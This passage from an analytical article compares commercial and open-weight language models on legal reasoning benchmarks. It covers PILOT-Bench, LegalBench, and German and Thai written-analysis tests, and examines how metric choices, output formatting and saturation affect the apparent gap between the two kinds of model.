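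Lawyers rarely file a model's answer without editing it. They might catch its errors, so a ten-point difference between two models could disappear in the finished briefs. But a fluent, wrong analysis could mislead them, and the model that writes better might then do more harm. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign lawyers to a high-scoring model, a low-scoring model or no model, give them the same files, and have other lawyers grade the results without knowing which model, if any, each lawyer had used. LegalScope and LegalReasonBench grade the model's text directly, so neither can show how much of a difference in scores remains after a lawyer's review.

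## Commercial and open-weight models compared

A patent firm that doesn't want to send a client's unpublished application to another company's servers could run an open-weight model on its own machines, but that model may be much worse at legal reasoning. In their abstract, Jang and colleagues report that commercial models consistently score above 0.75 on PILOT-Bench's issue task, while the strongest open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, scores about 0.56. They call this a substantial gap in reasoning capabilities.

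### The gap on the issue task

The 0.75 and the 0.56 come from different metrics. The abstract printed with the paper gives the 0.75 as micro-F1, which fits, but the 0.56 is Qwen's exact match. Qwen's micro-F1 is 0.774. Jang and colleagues' abstract on the ACL Anthology, the archive that hosts the paper, labels the 0.75 "Exact Match" instead. That can't be right, because no commercial model has an exact match above 0.596.

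These are both metrics for all nine models on the default input:

| Model | Access | Exact match | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Commercial | 0.596 | 0.797 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial | 0.587 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Commercial | 0.587 | 0.791 |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 0.575 | 0.786 |
| Solar Pro 2 | Commercial | 0.558 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | Open-weight | 0.556 | 0.774 |
| Mistral (7B) | Open-weight | 0.341 | 0.608 |
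| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Open-weight | 0.183 | 0.579 |
| T5Gemma (2B) | Open-weight | 0.077 | 0.447 |

Qwen trails Solar Pro 2 by about 35 appeals out of 15,482 on exact match and is slightly ahead on micro-F1. o3 leads Qwen by 3.9 points of exact match, or about 610 appeals, which is too many to be chance but only a fifth of the 19-point gap in the abstract. When the input includes the patent claims, Qwen overtakes Solar Pro 2 on exact match, 0.563 to 0.536. Jang and colleagues write in their results section that Qwen comes close to the commercial models. Qwen's published macro-F1 is much lower than o3's, mostly because of invalid answers.

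### Where the open-weight models fall behind

The other three open-weight models did much worse on issues, partly because of how they wrote their answers. Some answers were bare numbers such as 51 or 22, which aren't on the list of labels, and others were whole sentences beginning "The Examiner found that claims". Mistral's exact match was 0.341 on the default input, 0.264 when the two sides' arguments were merged and 0.420 when the claims were added. The correct labels were the same each time, and no commercial model's score moved by more than 2.4 points. A patent firm couldn't rely on Mistral for this task, whether its errors come from its knowledge of patent law or from how it handles instructions.

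Qwen trails the commercial models most on the rule task, where its micro-F1 is 0.197 against their 0.544 to 0.692, the widest such gap in PILOT-Bench. Llama gave no completely correct answers on this task in 15,482 appeals. The gap between Qwen and the commercial models is poor evidence of legal ability, however, because always answering "Others" beats every model on this task. When Jang and colleagues merged the two sides' arguments, Qwen's micro-F1 more than doubled, to 0.453, and its exact match reached 0.427, well ahead of Solar Pro 2's 0.253. Like Claude, Qwen probably answered "Others" more often.

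### What else differed between the two groups

Jang and colleagues chose open-weight models of 2 to 8 billion parameters because they had limited computing power, and they expect larger ones to do better. The commercial models were mostly leading products of large companies, which don't publish their sizes. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its being commercial or open-weight.

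Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, compared seven open-weight models with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the cheaper commercial models. The three tasks were classifying contract clauses, picking the right holding in CaseHOLD and naming the articles violated in human rights cases. Averaged over the tasks and five prompting styles, GPT-4o mini was correct 47.2% of the time. Qwen3-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, scored 46.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 35.3%, below five of the open-weight models.

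These averages hide differences between tasks. No model got more than 6.3% of the human rights cases completely right, which narrows the gaps between the models' averages. GPT-4o mini beat Qwen3-A3B on CaseHOLD, 62.2% to 55.8%, but Qwen was slightly ahead on contracts. Nemotron-9B, the largest open-weight model by active parameters, came last with 17.7%. It scored 30.5% on the contract task, where guessing would give 33.3%. The score is most likely below chance because Vaddi counts unreadable answers as wrong.

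PILOT-Bench also handled output format differently for the two groups. Jang and colleagues used a feature of the commercial providers' services to force those models' answers into a fixed format, but gave the open-weight models only examples of the format in the prompt. That handicap was avoidable, because anyone who runs an open-weight model also controls the software that picks each word and can block any answer that isn't allowed.

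Jang and colleagues then repaired the open-weight models' outputs, which favored those models. They fixed missing brackets, removed repeated labels and reassembled answers that a model had split into single letters. When the input included the claims, T5Gemma still gave no usable answer in about 440 cases, which Jang and colleagues left out of its scores. It is hard to say whether the repairs made up for the missing format control. Scoring the raw and repaired outputs separately would have shown how much of the gap came from formatting.

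Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had a further advantage because it had sorted the sentences in the test's input. Any benefit must be small, though, since Claude scored almost the same and had not helped prepare the input.

Whether a model reasons before answering can matter more than whether its weights are open. In Zhang and colleagues' case comparisons, the open-weight Qwen3-235B went from last place to first on the hardest task when it reasoned before answering, and gpt-oss-120b, also open-weight, nearly matched GPT-5.

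### A narrow spread on LegalBench

Newer and larger open-weight models come much closer to the commercial ones on LegalBench. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, runs the benchmark on new releases, and its table of 1 October 2026 covers 149 models. That table does not show which models are open-weight, so the access column below comes from other sources.

| Rank | Model | Access | Accuracy |
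|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | Commercial | 88.56% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | Commercial | 88.30% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Commercial | 86.97% |
| 14 | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 86.21% |
| 39 | GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 84.07% |
| 54 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 83.28% |
| 126 | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Open-weight | 69.56% |
| 144 | Mistral (7B) | Open-weight | 53.77% |
| 147 | GPT-5 nano | Commercial | 50.13% |

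Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is 2.35 points behind the leader. MiniMax-M3 ranks 19th with 85.42%. Its maker has published the weights of earlier models in the series, and if it has also published this one's, two open-weight models are in the top 20. The differences among OpenAI's models are far larger. GPT-5 scores 86.02%, GPT-5 mini 81.77% and GPT-5 nano 50.13%, which is lower than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023.

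A spread of two points could mean that the best models are about equally good at law, or that the test can no longer tell them apart. Vals AI takes the second view and calls LegalBench "largely saturated" as a single overall score. The rankings support this view, because newer models would beat older ones more reliably if LegalBench still distinguished between models at this level. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 84.32%, ahead of the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 (83.92%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (83.57%), and Grok 4.6 (86.31%) scores higher than its successor, Grok 4.7 (84.39%).

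Ambiguous questions may also keep scores below 100%. In one published by Vals AI, the model must say where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. A model that answered Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, and added that Rule 4 also contains notice requirements was marked incorrect. Vals AI concedes that the question is tricky because it only implies which notice it means. A lawyer might well have asked for clarification, and a better model could recover these marks only by learning how the question's author thinks.

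The table also measures little of the application step. Vals AI lists rule-application among the categories its data cover, but a human has to grade the explanations in that category. It is unlikely that anyone has graded them for 149 models, so the accuracy figures probably reflect mostly short answers. Vals AI reports that the best models score about 92% on issue-spotting and on conclusions, and at most 84% on rhetorical understanding. The IRAC steps that a script can score are therefore among the parts of the benchmark with the least room for improvement.

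Changing how a test is scored can widen the gaps between models again. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, legal experts list the points that a correct answer must contain, 9.35 on average, and a model gets credit for a question only if it includes all of them. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77%. If models met each point independently, that score would correspond to meeting about 94% of the points (0.94^9.35 ≈ 0.56), and a model that met 90% would score only 37%. The all-or-nothing rule can therefore turn a four-point gap in the share of points met into a 19-point gap in scores.

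### Written analysis in German and Thai

The clearest evidence of a remaining gap comes from tests in which the model writes a full analysis. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models German law exam cases. German students learn a four-step method close to IRAC: name the legal norm, define its elements, match the facts to each element (the application step) and state the result. GPT-5.4 mini scored each solution out of 100 against a rubric based on German grading practice, with 50 as the pass mark. The same models also answered 531 short yes/no questions.

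| Model | Access | Exam cases, mean score | Exam cases, passed | Yes/no answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial | 61.8 | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 60.4 | 78% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Commercial | 49.7 | 46% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 50.1 | 45% | 73% |
| Llama 4 | Open-weight | 36.1 | 4% | 77% |

Llama 4 and GPT-5.4 scored within two points of each other on the 531 yes/no questions, a difference that could easily be chance. But Llama 4 passed 4% of the 581 written cases, while GPT-5.4 passed 78%. A benchmark that scored only labels would have missed nearly all of that difference. The commercial models in the table also differ from one another. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model, does as well as GPT-5.4 mini but scores about ten points below GPT-5.4.

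Some of the gap may come from the set-up. Nagl and colleagues limited the length of the solutions, and the limit mostly cut off the smaller open-weight models. They used every model through a hosted service, where a commercial provider may add its own instructions or route a question to a different model, so they describe their results as effects of whole systems. Bias in the judge is a less likely explanation, because five other judges, one of them from DeepSeek, ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order. Memorised exams don't seem to explain the gap either. The leading commercial models beat the open-weight group by 16 points on the 581 cases, which had appeared in a journal, and by 20 points on 15 cases that Nagl and colleagues wrote themselves.

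The two groups also tended to fail in different ways. The leading commercial models sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words without going deeply into the application step. The open-weight models more often wrote a well-organised analysis of the wrong legal norm. In the mug appeal, that would mean carefully arguing about whether the mug is new when the examiner had rejected it only as obvious. This suggests that a lawyer could close part of the gap by giving the open-weight model the right rule.

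*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested that idea on 500 Thai court cases. The model reads the facts and gives a verdict, its reasoning and the sections of law that apply. Language models grade each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's rubric. The paper tested 33 models in three ways: from memory, with a tool for searching the law in force on the date of the decision, and with the sections the court cited already in the prompt. The third version removes the need to find the relevant law, so it comes close to testing the application step on its own.

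When given the sections containing the right rule, the 13 commercial models scored between 5.36 and 8.04 and the 20 open-weight models between 1.90 and 6.38. The commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the open-weight models in 39% to 79%. Supplying the rule helped but didn't close the gap between the two groups.

Five models appear in both this test and Vals AI's table:

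| Model | Access | LegalBench | Thai cases, search tool | Thai cases, sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Commercial | 88.51% | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Commercial | 88.30% | 7.54 | 7.63 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open-weight | 83.93% | 4.80 | 5.89 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 83.28% | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | Open-weight | 82.43% | 5.48 | 6.04 |

GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score less than a point apart on LegalBench, but 1.6 points apart on a harder test with the search tool, which is scored out of ten. This pattern is typical of saturation, where models score nearly the same on an easier test but differ considerably on a harder one.

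Qwen3-8B, which tied with the commercial models on PILOT-Bench's issue task, was also in the Thai test. It scored 2.57 with the sections supplied and 0.96 when given a search tool, which it never used. The weakest commercial model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 5.36 and 4.62. The Thai language probably accounts for some of the gap, and the commercial models were a year newer than those in PILOT-Bench. Still, the gap is a good reason not to take the tie on patent issues as a sign that Qwen reasons about law as well as o3 does. In the patent task, the examiner usually names the section in the text, and a small model can find it there.

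Commercial developers may have trained their models on more Thai and German text, so a lead in those languages may not carry over to a US patent appeal. Open-weight models kept up with commercial ones on the English-language case comparisons of Zhang and colleagues, but those cases are only short lists of facts. A test that used long files in English and included the best models of both kinds would show more about how they compare than any of these studies.

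Both written tests also left out the best open-weight model, Kimi K3. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general test of ability, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and the next open-weight model, GLM 5.2, scored 51. Kimi K3 might therefore have narrowed the gap on the Thai cases, but the index is a weak guide. Among the eight models with the highest index scores, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.19 between the index and their own ranking.

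A group's average score also depends on which models are in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, mostly on recall of legal facts. Commercial models averaged 0.804 and open-weight models 0.716, but the best open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and GLM 4.6, scored about as well as the commercial ones. The reported p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that commercial models can't be worse. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

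A model's price can matter more to a firm than its average score. On the Thai cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each cost 2.4 cents per case, but DeepSeek scored 6.39 and Haiku scored 4.62. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.55 but cost $1.74 per case, about 70 times as much.

### Training small models to reason in IRAC steps

Some researchers try to close the gap by training small open-weight models on legal reasoning. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* introduces IRAC-R1, a two-stage method. The small model first trains on IRAC-form analyses written by a stronger model, then practises by itself and receives a reward for keeping to the IRAC structure. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Bar Exam QA, a set of US bar exam questions, from 47.9% to 58.1%. Adding the passage of law that contains the answer raised it to 61.5%. The study attributes the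 gain to the IRAC structure rather than to step-by-step reasoning in general.

A gain of ten points is substantial for a model of this size. The reward may be a weakness, because an analysis can have all four parts without connecting the rule to the facts, as in the explanation of the bike sale. The better exam scores suggest that the model learned more than the four-part format, but they measure only final answers. Graded explanations would be better evidence of whether it can apply a rule to facts.

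The study also concludes that the main bottleneck appears to be finding the right law rather than reasoning about it, but its results don't fit that conclusion well. With the right passage in the prompt, the trained model gained only 3.4 points and still got 38.5% of the questions wrong. Those errors can't come from a failed search, so they must come from reading or applying the passage. The Thai results also suggest a problem beyond search, since the open-weight models still trailed when given the court's sections.

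Other teams have trained models in a similar way. In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that two-stage training consistently improved small models' scores on LegalBench and on LawBench, a Chinese benchmark. It also found that older specialised legal models scored below recent general ones, and suggests that legal training can't make up for a weak starting model.

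The Thai test includes nine models that developers had trained further on Thai or legal text, with mixed results. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal scored 0.59 points higher than the model it was built on, GLM 5.3 Flash, when given the court's sections, but 0.17 points lower when answering from memory. It seems to have learned to apply law rather than to remember it, which is what IRAC training aims for. Its maker sells it as a commercial model, although it started from an open-weight one. OpenThai 2.0 Legal scored 0.86 points below its starting model with the sections supplied, and it stopped using the search tool.

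A firm may gain more by starting with a better model than by training a weaker one in law. On LegalBench, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, which has no special legal training, scores almost 13 points higher than the Qwen 2.5 model that IRAC-R1 started from.
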